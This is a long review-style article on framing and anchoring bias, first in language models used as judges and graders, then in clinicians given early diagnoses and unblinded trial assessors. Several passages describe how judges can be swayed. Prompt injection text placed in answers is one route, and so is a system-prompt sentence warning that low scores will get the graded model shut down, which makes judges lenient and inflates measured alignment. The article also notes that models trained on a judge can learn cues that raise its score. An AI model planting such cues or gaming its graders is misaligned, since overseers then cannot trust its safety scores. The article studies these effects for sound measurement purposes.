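# Framing and anchoring bias in language models used as judges and graders

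## What an AI judge sees besides the work it grades

A large language model (LLM) can grade work, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". Someone gives the model a submission, such as an answer, a code change or the record of a software agent's actions, along with grading instructions. The model, called a judge or grader, returns a verdict. Framing and anchoring bias arise when something other than the submission changes that verdict, such as a score from an earlier round, an author's name or a remark about what a low grade will lead to. Psychologists described both effects in people about half a century ago, and physicians know them from patients who arrive already diagnosed.

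### How a judge prompt is built

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material to grade, C is the context around it, ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model and E is the evaluation. The joining matters for bias because the model computes its verdict from the whole text, even when headings in the prompt mark where the submission begins and ends.

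Real judge prompts tend to be short and plain. The one in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) opens by describing the model as a fair judge, then lists an instruction, the response to it and a rubric, which is a written grading standard. The model must write feedback first and then give a whole number from 0 to 4. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge gets one rubric item at a time and returns an explanation followed by true or false. A response that misses any required part of an item fails that item. Other prompts put two answers side by side. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the judge must choose A, B or a tie and is told to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants.

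Many working systems also give the judge metadata, or information about the submission. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) imitate this practice in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Their judge receives the task, the answer and the rubric, plus one line with an attempt number and a note that this is a revision, and another with a prior score. It returns a new score from 0 to 5, a decision to accept or reject, and a rationale. Such lines can appear without anyone intending to influence the judge. When a pipeline sends rejected work back for revision, the text that the next judge receives may still contain the old score, a label from an earlier stage, or the judge's own grade from the previous round.

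### What the verdicts are for

The most familiar use of AI judges is evaluation. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini grades written solutions on the scale of the German state examination, where 4 of 18 points is a pass. In safety tests, the judge instead labels each response safe or unsafe. A model's measured alignment is the share of its outputs that a judge passes as safe, honest or as instructed, so it depends on the judge as well as on the outputs. Inflation is a rise in this share caused by wording around the outputs when the outputs themselves stay the same.

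Developers also train models on judges' verdicts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers tasks whose answers can't be checked mechanically, so a judge has to supply the training signal. Often the signal comes from a reward model, which learns from past judgments to score new responses. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, describe a reward model as typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. The model being trained can then learn to produce cues that raise the score.

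Scalable oversight refers to methods for having weaker or less informed judges supervise work they could not check unaided. For example, a small model might have to approve a long programming job done by a much stronger one. When the record includes a confident summary, the judge has little else to rely on, so one would expect framing to matter a great deal in this setting.

### Frames, anchors and diagnostic momentum

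A frame is wording or information around a submission that changes how it is presented but not its quality. A shop, for example, can label the same minced beef "80% lean" or "20% fat". In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups chose surgery more often when the figures gave the chance of living rather than the chance of dying.

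Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) is the classic demonstration of framing bias. They asked 152 people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose the first. Another 155 people were given the same choice, described in deaths instead of lives saved. Only 22% of them chose the first programme, under which 400 people would certainly die.

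An anchor is an earlier value or label that pulls a new judgment toward itself. The asking price of a house does this to a buyer's estimate of its worth. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) lists a triage label, a preliminary test result and another clinician's first impression as examples of anchors in hospitals.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the standard anchoring experiment. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

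Diagnostic momentum is the growth of certainty in a diagnosis as it passes from person to person without new evidence. Relias Media's *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond*, adapted from a 2003 paper by P. Croskerry, describes a possible diagnosis passing through patients, paramedics, nurses and physicians until it is considered definite and every alternative has been excluded. AI pipelines have the same structure wherever one model's tentative label becomes part of the next model's input.

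### Where a frame can sit

Some frames are part of the submission itself. Lukassen and colleagues test several, including an invented citation added to an answer and a rewrite of the answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Whoever submits the work controls this text and can easily use it to influence the judge on purpose. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes judge prompts with added rules against prompt injection, which is text in an answer written to look like an instruction to the judge. The effects of frames inside the work are also the hardest to separate from the effects of its quality. Lukassen and colleagues concede that some of their fake citations are implausible, so a judge may be right to mark an answer down for one, and that an emotional rewrite may also make an answer less clear.

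Other frames are in the submission's metadata, such as the prior score in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, or the name of a famous model where the prompt would normally have "Assistant A". Whoever builds the pipeline decides whether to include these lines, and can usually delete them without changing the submission.

The judge's instructions can also introduce a frame. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, add one sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the material to be graded. Depending on the condition, the judge reads that low scores will get the graded model retrained, that low scores will get it permanently shut down, or that high scores will get it deployed to millions of users. Because the sentence isn't about any particular submission, it can shift every verdict in a test at once, and someone who looks only at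 the graded outputs won't find it.

### When an earlier verdict ought to count

A judge's shift toward a cue is a bias only if the cue is uninformative or the judge gives it more weight than it deserves. The wheel of fortune gave no information about the United Nations, and the people in the experiment saw it spin. Earlier scores and named sources usually do carry some information. A competent reviewer who fails a piece of code has usually noticed a problem, and a second reviewer who gives that verdict no weight is ignoring evidence.

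Bayes' rule gives the right weight. Suppose a judge has read a submission and puts the chance that it is good at 60%, so that the odds of bad to good are 2 to 3. The judge then learns that an earlier reviewer failed it. This reviewer fails 80% of bad submissions and 20% of good ones, and makes errors unrelated to the judge's own. A "fail" is thus four times as likely to come from a bad submission as from a good one. That ratio, the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds:

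| What the judge learns | Likelihood ratio | Odds, bad to good | Chance that the work is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | none | 2 to 3 | 60% |
| The reviewer's "fail" | 4 | 8 to 3 | 27% |
| A "fail" from a coin toss | 1 | 2 to 3 | 60% |
| The "fail" and a copy of it, wrongly counted as two opinions | 4 × 4 | 32 to 3 | 9% |

Moving from 60% to 27% is correct here, so ignoring the reviewer would be a mistake. Moving to 27% because of a coin toss is anchoring. Moving to 10% on the reviewer's word alone is also an error, because it gives the verdict more than three times the weight the facts support. The last row shows diagnostic momentum, in which a second clinician or model passes on the first verdict without looking again, and the copy is treated as new evidence. The assumption that errors are unrelated matters a good deal in practice. If the reviewer and the judge are the same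 model reading the same text, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the earlier "fail" is worth less than a factor of four.

In hospital records it is often unclear which row applies. *"Anchoring bias" can delay testing and diagnosis by physicians*, from UCLA Health, reports that emergency physicians were a third less likely to test for a blood clot in the lung when the visit reason named a patient's known heart failure instead of shortness of breath. But JournalFeed points out that the label was probably not random, so it may have given the physicians accurate information. Anchors can even help. Martínez and Martínez note that clinicians make better calibrated estimates when they start from the actual frequency of a disease, which people otherwise tend to ignore.

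Experimenters can settle whether a judge is right to trust a cue by making the cue worthless. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their prior scores at random, so the scores had no connection with the answers, but presented each one to the judges as a real earlier evaluation. A perfectly rational judge that assumed the earlier evaluators were competent might also have changed its grade. Such an experiment can show that the grade depends on the metadata, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the grade, whether or not the judge was reasonable to trust the score.

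Blinding avoids the problem by withholding information that should not affect the assessment. The judge in *BenGER*, for example, receives the task, a reference solution and the solution to grade, but not the source of that solution. Telling a judge to disregard a name that is still in the prompt is a weaker measure. Blinding a judge to an earlier verdict can make sense even when that verdict is informative. If the first judge's opinion has already influenced the second judge's grade, averaging the two grades counts that opinion twice. It is cleaner to get both grades independently and then combine them.

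### The paired test

Submissions with high earlier scores are probably better work than submissions with low ones, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about how the scores affect the judge. In a paired test, the same judge grades the same submission with and without the frame, so topic, length, difficulty and quality can't explain a difference in the grades.

Gupta and colleagues fixed a set of 1,520 responses before judging began, then had the judge grade each one under a neutral prompt and under each version that included a sentence about consequences. They coded "unsafe" as 1 and "safe" as 0, subtracted the neutral verdict from the framed verdict for each response, and averaged the differences. A negative average means the judge was more lenient under the framed prompt, which raises measured alignment by the same amount even though the responses are unchanged.

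Either the frame or chance can still produce a difference. Gupta and colleagues attribute any nonzero shift to the framing, which is too strong for at least one of their three judges. They ran that judge at a temperature of 0.6, where a model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can give different verdicts on different runs. Their significance tests are the better guide because they check whether the imbalance between lenient and strict changes is larger than chance would produce.

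Lukassen and colleagues send every original prompt twice to measure how often a judge's verdict changes by chance. They subtract this rate from the share of verdicts that change when the cue is added, and call the difference the excess. One of their judges, Solar Decide, changed about one verdict in ten on repeated prompts from one of the two datasets. If 14 in 100 of such a judge's verdicts changed when the cue was added, the excess would be only about 4 in 100.

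The correction can change which type of judge looks more robust. The study covers eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text and almost never change a verdict by chance. The median model of this type looked more robust than the median 2026 language-model judge in eight of eleven tests when measured by the raw share of unchanged verdicts, but in three when measured by the excess.

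The excess and the average shift measure different things. If a frame turns ten passes into fails and ten fails into passes among 100 submissions, the average shift is zero and measured alignment doesn't change, but twenty submissions get a different verdict. The average shift is what someone needs to tell how far a safety score is inflated, while the excess matters more to someone whose own work is being graded.

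A paired test measures the effect of everything that differs between the two prompts, which may be more than the experimenter intended. The anchored prompt used by Kapetanovic and colleagues adds an attempt number as well as the prior score, so, as they note, the effect is that of the whole added block. A neutral addition helps separate the effect of what is added from the effect of adding anything at all. When Lukassen and colleagues attached notes about an assistant's identity, such as "female" or "refugee", the median excess was 3 verdicts in 100. A note reading "software engineer" gave 4, so the presence of a note moved the verdicts, whatever identity it named.

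The effect of a cue also depends on which answer contains it. The typed decision models in the study tended to mark down answers with an invented citation. When the worse of two answers had the citation, the median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, and an experimenter who tested only this arrangement would have mistaken the bias for skill. Accuracy fell from 66% to 41% when the citation was in the better answer instead.

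## Experiments and patient records on clinicians given an early diagnosis

### How a guess becomes a diagnosis

Croskerry (2002), in *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making*, listed thirty biases and failed mental shortcuts that affect emergency physicians. One of them, "diagnosis momentum", starts with an opinion about what is causing the symptoms. That opinion may come from a non-medical source, such as a friend or relative of the patient, yet look almost certain by the time the patient sees a physician. Croskerry separates this from premature closure, in which a single physician accepts a diagnosis without checking it properly. Momentum may involve several people, and none of them has to be especially careless.

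In emergency departments for US military veterans, a triage nurse fills in a field called "Patient Visit Reason" before a physician sees the patient. For someone with congestive heart failure who arrives short of breath, the nurse may enter "SOB" or "SOB/CHF". The longer entry puts a cause beside the symptom before anyone has looked for one. It is also too short to record any doubt the patient or nurse had about that cause. Croskerry calls such labels convenient shorthand and warns that whoever uses one has inherited someone else's thinking.

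A physician who then reads "CHF" on the chart is likely to order a blood test for B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), which helps to detect worsening heart failure, and may not think of a blood clot in the lung. A high BNP looks like confirmation, but BNP can be high in a patient with chronic heart failure on an ordinary day, and a large clot can raise it too. Croskerry writes that "Diagnoses may gather momentum without gathering verification." In this example, the next physician sees a diagnosis with a test to support it, although nobody has examined an alternative.

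*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes two similar effects in forensic science. In a "bias cascade", a single piece of biasing information reaches several people. For example, a crime scene investigator might learn that a suspect has a criminal record and mention it to the fingerprint examiner. In a "bias snowball", each person passes on a biased conclusion along with the original information, so later examiners are exposed to more bias. Suppose an eyewitness picks out a suspect, a DNA examiner who knows this leans toward a match, and the fingerprint examiner then hears about both. A court that hears from all three counts the eyewitness more than once, just as a language model judge does when it treats a copied "fail" as a second opinion.

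Diagnostic momentum can be a cascade or a snowball. It is a cascade while the nurse's "CHF" stays on the chart for everyone to read. It becomes a snowball once a physician adds "CHF, BNP raised", because a later reader can't easily tell that the new entry depends on the old one. A second opinion protects people only when it is independent. Dror cites an Oregon court that in April 2024 barred prosecutors from presenting a firearms examiner's conclusions as verified, because the verifier had known them beforehand.

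Croskerry and Dror argue mostly from cases and general psychology, and these biases have been measured less often than their fame suggests. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, screened 500 articles and kept 16, nine of them primary research. Three dealt with anchoring: an interview study, a registry study and a qualitative study of end-of-life decisions. Identifying biases in past cases is also unreliable. Martínez and Martínez cite an experiment in which even experts on diagnostic error often disagreed about which biases a case contained. A better method is to vary the early diagnosis deliberately and observe what clinicians do.

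### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, used a talking mannequin to play a patient with chest pain and breathlessness from a heart attack. Each of 156 medical students had a few minutes to assess him. The patient said he had phoned his family doctor, who told him to go to hospital at once. He told a random third of the students that the doctor's reason was a medical emergency. He told the others that it was a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism, which is a blood clot in the lung. The rest of the script was the same for everyone.

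The heart attack was recognized by 92% of students who heard no diagnosis and 94% of those who heard the correct one. Among students who heard the wrong diagnosis, pulmonary embolism, only 27% got it right, even with an extra minute, and 60% concluded that it was an embolism. In a second trial, with 44 physicians, the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy from 95% to 65%. That trial stopped early after a planned interim check, and trials that stop early for a positive result tend to overstate the effect. Among those who heard the wrong diagnosis, 21 of 23 physicians either found the heart attack or ordered the electrocardiogram that would probably have revealed it, compared with 28 of 52 students.

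The family doctor's opinion deserved only limited weight because it rested on a phone call, while the participants could question and examine the patient. On a questionnaire, the misled students who got the diagnosis wrong knew as much about heart attacks as those who got it right, so ignorance doesn't explain the errors. The students who got it right were more likely to have asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread.

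Written referrals had a much milder effect. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (2022), Staal, Speelman and colleagues gave Dutch medical interns six fictional letters from general practitioners. Two letters named only the main complaint, two suggested the correct diagnosis and two suggested a plausible wrong one, with the versions rotated among the interns. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.46 with no suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with an incorrect one. These differences could easily be due to chance. The interns' confidence hardly changed, but they listed fewer alternative diagnoses after a suggestion, averaging 1.52 when it was correct and 1.42 when it was incorrect, compared with 1.85 without one.

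Wrong suggestions may still be harmful, because the main analysis covers only 39 interns with two letters of each type and could easily have missed a real drop of ten percentage points. The averages also hide large differences between cases. Two of 12 interns found a twisted ovary without help, and six of 12 did when the letter suggested it. All 12 recognized heart failure from a neutral letter, but only 11 of 16 did when the letter named it. Each version of a case had only about a dozen answers, so these differences are at best leads for later research. The interns wrote their lists of alternatives only after diagnosing all six cases, so the lists may reflect a second look more than the original reasoning.

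Staal and colleagues suggest that beginners resist a wrong suggestion better than experienced physicians because they reason more deliberately. But students in the mannequin trials did far worse than physicians, which suggests the opposite. A difference between the tasks seems a more likely explanation. The interns were given every finding, while the people with the mannequin learned only what they asked about or examined, so a narrow line of questioning left them with less evidence.

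Complete information does not fully prevent bias, however, because people can skim it. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 students twelve written cases, some with a striking but misleading detail. In one, a man with liver cirrhosis had once had surgery for prostate cancer. Accuracy was 0.27 without such a detail, 0.17 when it came at the end and 0.11 when it came at the beginning. Students also read faster when the detail came first, at 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49. They even read the examination findings faster, though these were on a later screen. When the detail came last, reading time did not clearly change. The researchers told students to hurry and told them that first impressions are often correct, which probably enlarged the effect.

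Wording alone can also change which diseases a physician considers. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, Monick and Zhang (2025) used two versions of an embolism case with the same clinical facts. One opened with textbook cues such as "hemoptysis" and "tachycardia". The other scattered the same findings through the text in plainer terms, such as "blood-tinged sputum" and a heart rate of 110. Thirty-nine emergency physicians named their top three diagnoses, some of them against a 62-second countdown. The version affected whether they named embolism (P = .01), while the countdown had no clear effect on this (P = .09).

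Among the 32 physicians who named embolism, both the textbook version and the countdown made it more likely to come first. The estimates are very rough. The odds ratio for the textbook version was 13.6, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 85.9. A second case, about scarring of the lungs, was unusable because only 9% of the physicians thought of the disease. The frame in the embolism case helped because it pointed toward the right answer. Similar cues would presumably mislead physicians if the patient had some other illness.

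*Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* found that residents, who are physicians in specialist training, were no more ready to accept an incorrect suggestion after a series of correct ones. This result bears on whether clinicians become less careful in ordinary practice, where most suggestions are probably correct.

### Heart failure on the triage note

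In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) analyzed 108,019 visits to Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who came in short of breath. The triage note mentioned heart failure in only 4.1% of the visits. UCLA Health's figure of a third less testing comes from this study. The table gives the results, adjusted for differences between the patients.

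| Outcome | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Minutes from arrival to that test | 90.4 | 74.9 | +15.5 (5.7 to 25.3) |
| BNP test | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Embolism diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

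The 30-day figure matters most for interpreting the others. Ly and colleagues found that patients whose notes mentioned "CHF" were no less likely than other patients to turn out to have an embolism over the following month. If nurses had written "CHF" mainly for patients whose breathlessness really came from the heart, embolism would have been rarer in that group, and physicians would have been right to test them less. The note had a likelihood ratio of about 1 for embolism, so it gave physicians no good reason to test a third less often. Physicians most likely found the same clots later.

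The 30-day estimate is imprecise, though. About 4,400 visits had the note, and before adjustment roughly 44 of them led to an embolism diagnosis within 30 days, but only about two during the visit. The confidence interval includes a rate about a fifth lower among patients with the note, which would justify part of the drop in testing. The measure also assumes that a missed clot keeps causing symptoms until someone finds it. It would exclude a patient who died without a diagnosis and include a clot that formed after the visit.

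Confounding is a bigger problem because nobody assigned the notes at random. Patients with "CHF" on the note had lived with heart failure for longer and had more hospital admissions for it. They were less likely to have had cancer, an earlier clot or a racing heart. Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences and compared visits to the same physician, so differences in how cautious physicians are can't explain the result. A smaller matched sample gave similar figures. But the records lacked other signs that a physician would notice, such as coughing up blood or swelling in both legs, and facts that the nurse knew, such as a history of repeated flare-ups.

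The equal 30-day rates are evidence against any confounder that makes embolism less likely. They don't rule out the influence of the patient, which Ly and colleagues and Croskerry both consider. Someone who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the physician the same thing, so the physician may be responding to the patient rather than to the note.

Even if the note delayed some diagnoses, it explains little of the overall delay in finding clots. Physicians caught only about one in five of the embolisms eventually diagnosed during the visit when the note was absent, compared with about one in fifteen when it was present.

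The study by Ly and colleagues covers a single step, from triage to physician, whereas Croskerry's account of momentum involves several. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* covers later steps, in 21,136 visits in Québec City that ended in hospital admission. About half involved at least one handoff between physicians. Handoffs were not significantly associated with death in hospital (risk ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.30), intensive care or length of stay. This result is mildly reassuring about handoffs in general but provides little evidence about labels, because a handoff can pass on a wrong diagnosis or bring in someone who questions it, and the two effects could cancel out.

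### Anchoring or confirmation bias?

Ly and colleagues describe their result as consistent with anchoring. Martínez and Martínez argue that many vignette studies use this term without showing that anchoring occurred. Their main example is an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues, in which a patient's own suggestion of a serious disease influenced physicians. Martínez and Martínez accept that result but question whether anchoring explains it.

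An anchor in the strict sense is a starting point from which people adjust too little. It can work even when it is meaningless, as the number on the wheel of fortune was. Confirmation bias requires a hypothesis. A physician who has one looks for evidence in its favor, reads ambiguous findings as support and examines contrary findings more critically. A patient who asks about cancer could set off either process, and both might lead to the same diagnosis. Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues didn't record what the physicians suspected before they heard the suggestion, so the two can't be distinguished in their data.

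Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment in which physicians see either a neutral cue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", or a suggested disease, and write down a hypothesis either before or after seeing it. Experimenters would also track which tests and facts the physicians ask for. The neutral cue seems the weaker part of this plan, because it can shift an estimate toward 47 but doesn't point to any disease. Recording a hypothesis before seeing the cue is more useful, and sequential unmasking relies on the same step.

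In the veterans' records, physicians ordered fewer tests for embolism and more for heart failure, the kind of lopsided testing that Martínez and Martínez associate with confirmation bias. The misled students in the mannequin trial, by contrast, asked a median of one question specific to embolism, so most of them seem to have accepted the diagnosis without seeking support for it. Among the misled physicians, 52% measured D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, compared with 17% of the physicians who had heard no diagnosis. But a normal D-dimer is evidence against a clot, so ordering the test can be a fair way to check the suggested diagnosis.

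Measures of attention are also inconclusive. In the eye-tracking experiment *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, residents looked at information relevant to the incorrect diagnosis for about as long whether the suggested diagnosis was correct or incorrect. They took longer overall when it was incorrect, the opposite of what we would expect if they had accepted it hastily. Al Essa and colleagues found faster reading times, which they interpret as a sign of premature closure, but they concede that confirmation bias could also produce them.

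Withholding the label prevents both anchoring and confirmation bias, so the distinction between them matters mostly after the clinician has seen it. According to Martínez and Martínez, a pause or an alternative starting point may be enough to counter anchoring, while confirmation bias calls for a deliberate search for contrary evidence.

### Measuring the search as well as the answer

Final accuracy can hide a suggestion's influence because it depends on whether the suggestion is right. In a hospital where most early diagnoses are correct, accuracy could rise even as physicians check less. Accuracy also can't improve on a case that everyone already solves, such as the heart failure that all 12 interns recognized. How broadly clinicians search can reveal the influence in both situations. Staal's interns listed fewer alternatives after both correct and incorrect suggestions. The students in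 the mannequin trial asked 1.8 questions a minute without a suggested diagnosis, 1.3 with the correct one and 1.4 with the wrong one.

A narrow search also affects whoever sees the patient next. Staal and colleagues point out that a disease already on the list of possible diagnoses is easier to reconsider if the illness takes an unexpected course. Even a physician who reaches the right diagnosis can pass on a record in which nobody has tested any other explanation.

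Confidence in an early diagnosis may be one reason clinicians consider fewer alternatives. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) gave UK family physicians a long list of possible diagnoses early in a case. Earlier studies had found that such lists improve accuracy. In the first of three experiments, the list made little difference to the 194 physicians, who changed their initial diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without it. Across the experiments, though, physicians who were more confident in their first diagnosis sought less information and considered fewer alternatives. This correlation doesn't show that confidence was the cause, since a physician may be confident because the case is clear. Kourtidis and colleagues also suspect that a list can backfire when physicians see their own guess on it and become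 more confident in that guess.

The randomized experiments can show that a suggestion caused a change, but only with mannequins and written cases. The veterans' records cover real patients and tests, but they can't fully separate the effect of the note from the effect of the nurse's reasons for writing it. Measuring the search helps with both problems, because it shows what the clinician did between reading the suggestion and settling on a diagnosis.

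Asking fewer questions does not always lead to a worse diagnosis. The students who heard the correct diagnosis asked the fewest questions, and 94% of them were right. An early diagnosis can also change what clinicians investigate without much change in how many questions they ask. The physicians who heard the wrong diagnosis asked a median of 11 questions, compared with 10 for the others. But 35% of them examined the patient's legs, where lung clots often start, compared with 5% of the others. Only 21% gave nitroglycerin, a treatment for the chest pain of a heart attack, compared with 76% of the others.

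## Trials and reading studies on blinding human assessors

Withholding an early diagnosis is the surest way to keep it from influencing the next physician. Since about 1950, clinical trials have similarly withheld which treatment each patient received. Someone in a trial has to judge whether a wound has healed or a tremor has improved. If that assessor knows who got the new treatment and hopes it works, the knowledge can change the score even if the patient's condition is the same. Blinding the assessor prevents this. It is separate from blinding patients and their doctors, who can alter the outcome itself by behaving differently.

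### The same patients scored twice

Some trials have used both blinded and unblinded assessors for the same outcome. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, gathered results from 21 of them, with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no and mostly matters of judgment, such as whether a fracture had healed. The reviewers left out trials in which the two kinds of assessor could see each other's results. They also left out trials in which a blinded committee reviewed unblinded clinicians' verdicts, because these committees often know what the clinicians decided.

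They compared the two sets of scores with a ratio of odds ratios. Suppose 100 patients get a new dressing, 100 get the usual one, and the assessors count the wounds that have not healed:

| Assessor | Not healed, new dressing | Not healed, usual dressing | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | (40/60) ÷ (50/50) = 0.67 |
| Unblinded | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | (30/70) ÷ (50/50) = 0.43 |

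An odds ratio below 1 favors the new dressing. Dividing the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one gives 0.43 ÷ 0.67 = 0.64, and a result below 1 means the unblinded assessor saw a larger benefit. In this example, the unblinded assessor saw 20 fewer unhealed wounds per 100 patients with the new dressing, twice as large a reduction as the 10 the blinded assessor saw.

The pooled figure for the 21 real trials was also 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. Unblinded assessors therefore exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. When Hróbjartsson and colleagues used risks instead of odds, the exaggeration was 22%.

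*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) pooled 16 trials and found a similar bias in outcomes scored on a scale. The treatment benefit was 0.23 standard deviations larger when assessors were unblinded than when they were blinded (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). This made the benefit 68% larger, with a wide confidence interval of 14% to 230%.

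A third review by the same group covered the time until an event, such as a relapse. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, report its result as a ratio of hazard ratios. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in the two groups, and the ratio of hazard ratios reads the same way as a ratio of odds ratios. It was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) in standard trials. It was 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82) in an unusual set of trials that compared an oral drug for an eye infection with an intravenous form of the same drug. The unblinded assessors in those trials seem to have favored the older, intravenous form. The bias presumably follows the assessor's expectations, which may not favor the new treatment.

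The bias varied from trial to trial, as expectations do. Across the 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and in six of them the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average to correct any single trial's result.

### High agreement can hide a bias

In the 12 trials with data on agreement, blinded and unblinded assessors gave the same verdict on a median of 78% of patients. Most of the disagreements canceled out. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated that removing the bias from a trial's result would require changing the verdicts on a median of 2.5 patients, or 3% of those assessed. In one multiple sclerosis trial, changing two verdicts out of 140 was enough.

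Agreement is therefore a poor test for bias, because it reflects how many verdicts differ, not whether the differences favor one side. The same is true of the excess in a paired test of a language model judge.

The unblinded assessors were lenient toward both groups, but more so toward treated patients. Across all the trials, they recorded 984 treatment failures, 26% fewer than the 1,335 the blinded assessors recorded. They recorded 35% fewer failures among treated patients and 18% fewer in the control groups.

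A trial reports the difference between two groups, so some of this leniency cancels out. Measured alignment has no control group, so if a judge overlooks a quarter of the failures in a set of model outputs, every overlooked failure counts as a pass. The 26% is therefore a closer analogy to inflation in measured alignment than the 36%, although neither figure applies to AI judges. The 26% also doesn't prove that the unblinded assessors were wrong, since the blinded assessors could have been too strict.

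### Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones

Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors. More often, researchers take a meta-analysis, which pools trials of the same medical question, and compare the trials that blinded their assessors with those that did not. They then average this comparison over many meta-analyses. Page and colleagues combined four studies of this type and found practically no difference.

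Their four studies mixed judgment-based outcomes with objective ones, which could have diluted a real bias. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (the MetaBLIND study) by restricting the main analysis of assessor blinding to subjective outcomes. They also wrote to trial authors when a publication left the blinding unclear. They still found no average difference. The ratio also did not fall further below 1 as outcomes became more subjective. It was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, with wide intervals around both.

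Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled a larger set of studies in *The impact of blinding on trial results* and did find a difference between blinded and unblinded trials. The table lists the main estimates for blinding assessors.

| Review | What it compares | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012 | Two assessors in the same trial, mostly subjective outcomes | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
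| Pitre and colleagues | Two assessors in the same trial | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Page and colleagues | Separate trials, all outcomes | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Separate trials, subjective outcomes | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Separate trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |

The last figure weakens the claim that comparisons between trials find no effect, but Pitre and colleagues rate its certainty as low. Few of the underlying studies adjusted for other weaknesses in the trials. Pitre and colleagues report only one adjusted estimate, 1.04, which covers 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials, the same numbers as in MetaBLIND.

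### Why the two methods disagree

Trials that blind their assessors differ from other trials in many ways. In MetaBLIND, they had three times the odds of properly concealing the next treatment assignment from the staff enrolling patients, and twice the odds of having complete outcome data. These differences would normally make unblinded trials look more biased, so they can't easily explain a finding of no effect.

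But other differences between the trials could hide a bias. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that unblinded trials may more often be pragmatic ones, which admit a wide range of patients and control their treatment loosely, so the treatment does less good. Suppose the true odds ratio is 0.70 in tightly run blinded trials and 0.80 in looser unblinded ones. If unblinded assessors exaggerate the benefit enough to lower the odds ratio by an eighth, from 0.80 to 0.70, both groups of trials report the same result, and comparing them would not reveal the bias.

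Errors in classifying trials as blinded or unblinded also push the ratio toward 1, as does blinding that fails partway through. The comparison can also only use meta-analyses that include both kinds of trial, so it leaves out fields where researchers consider blinding so important that everyone does it.

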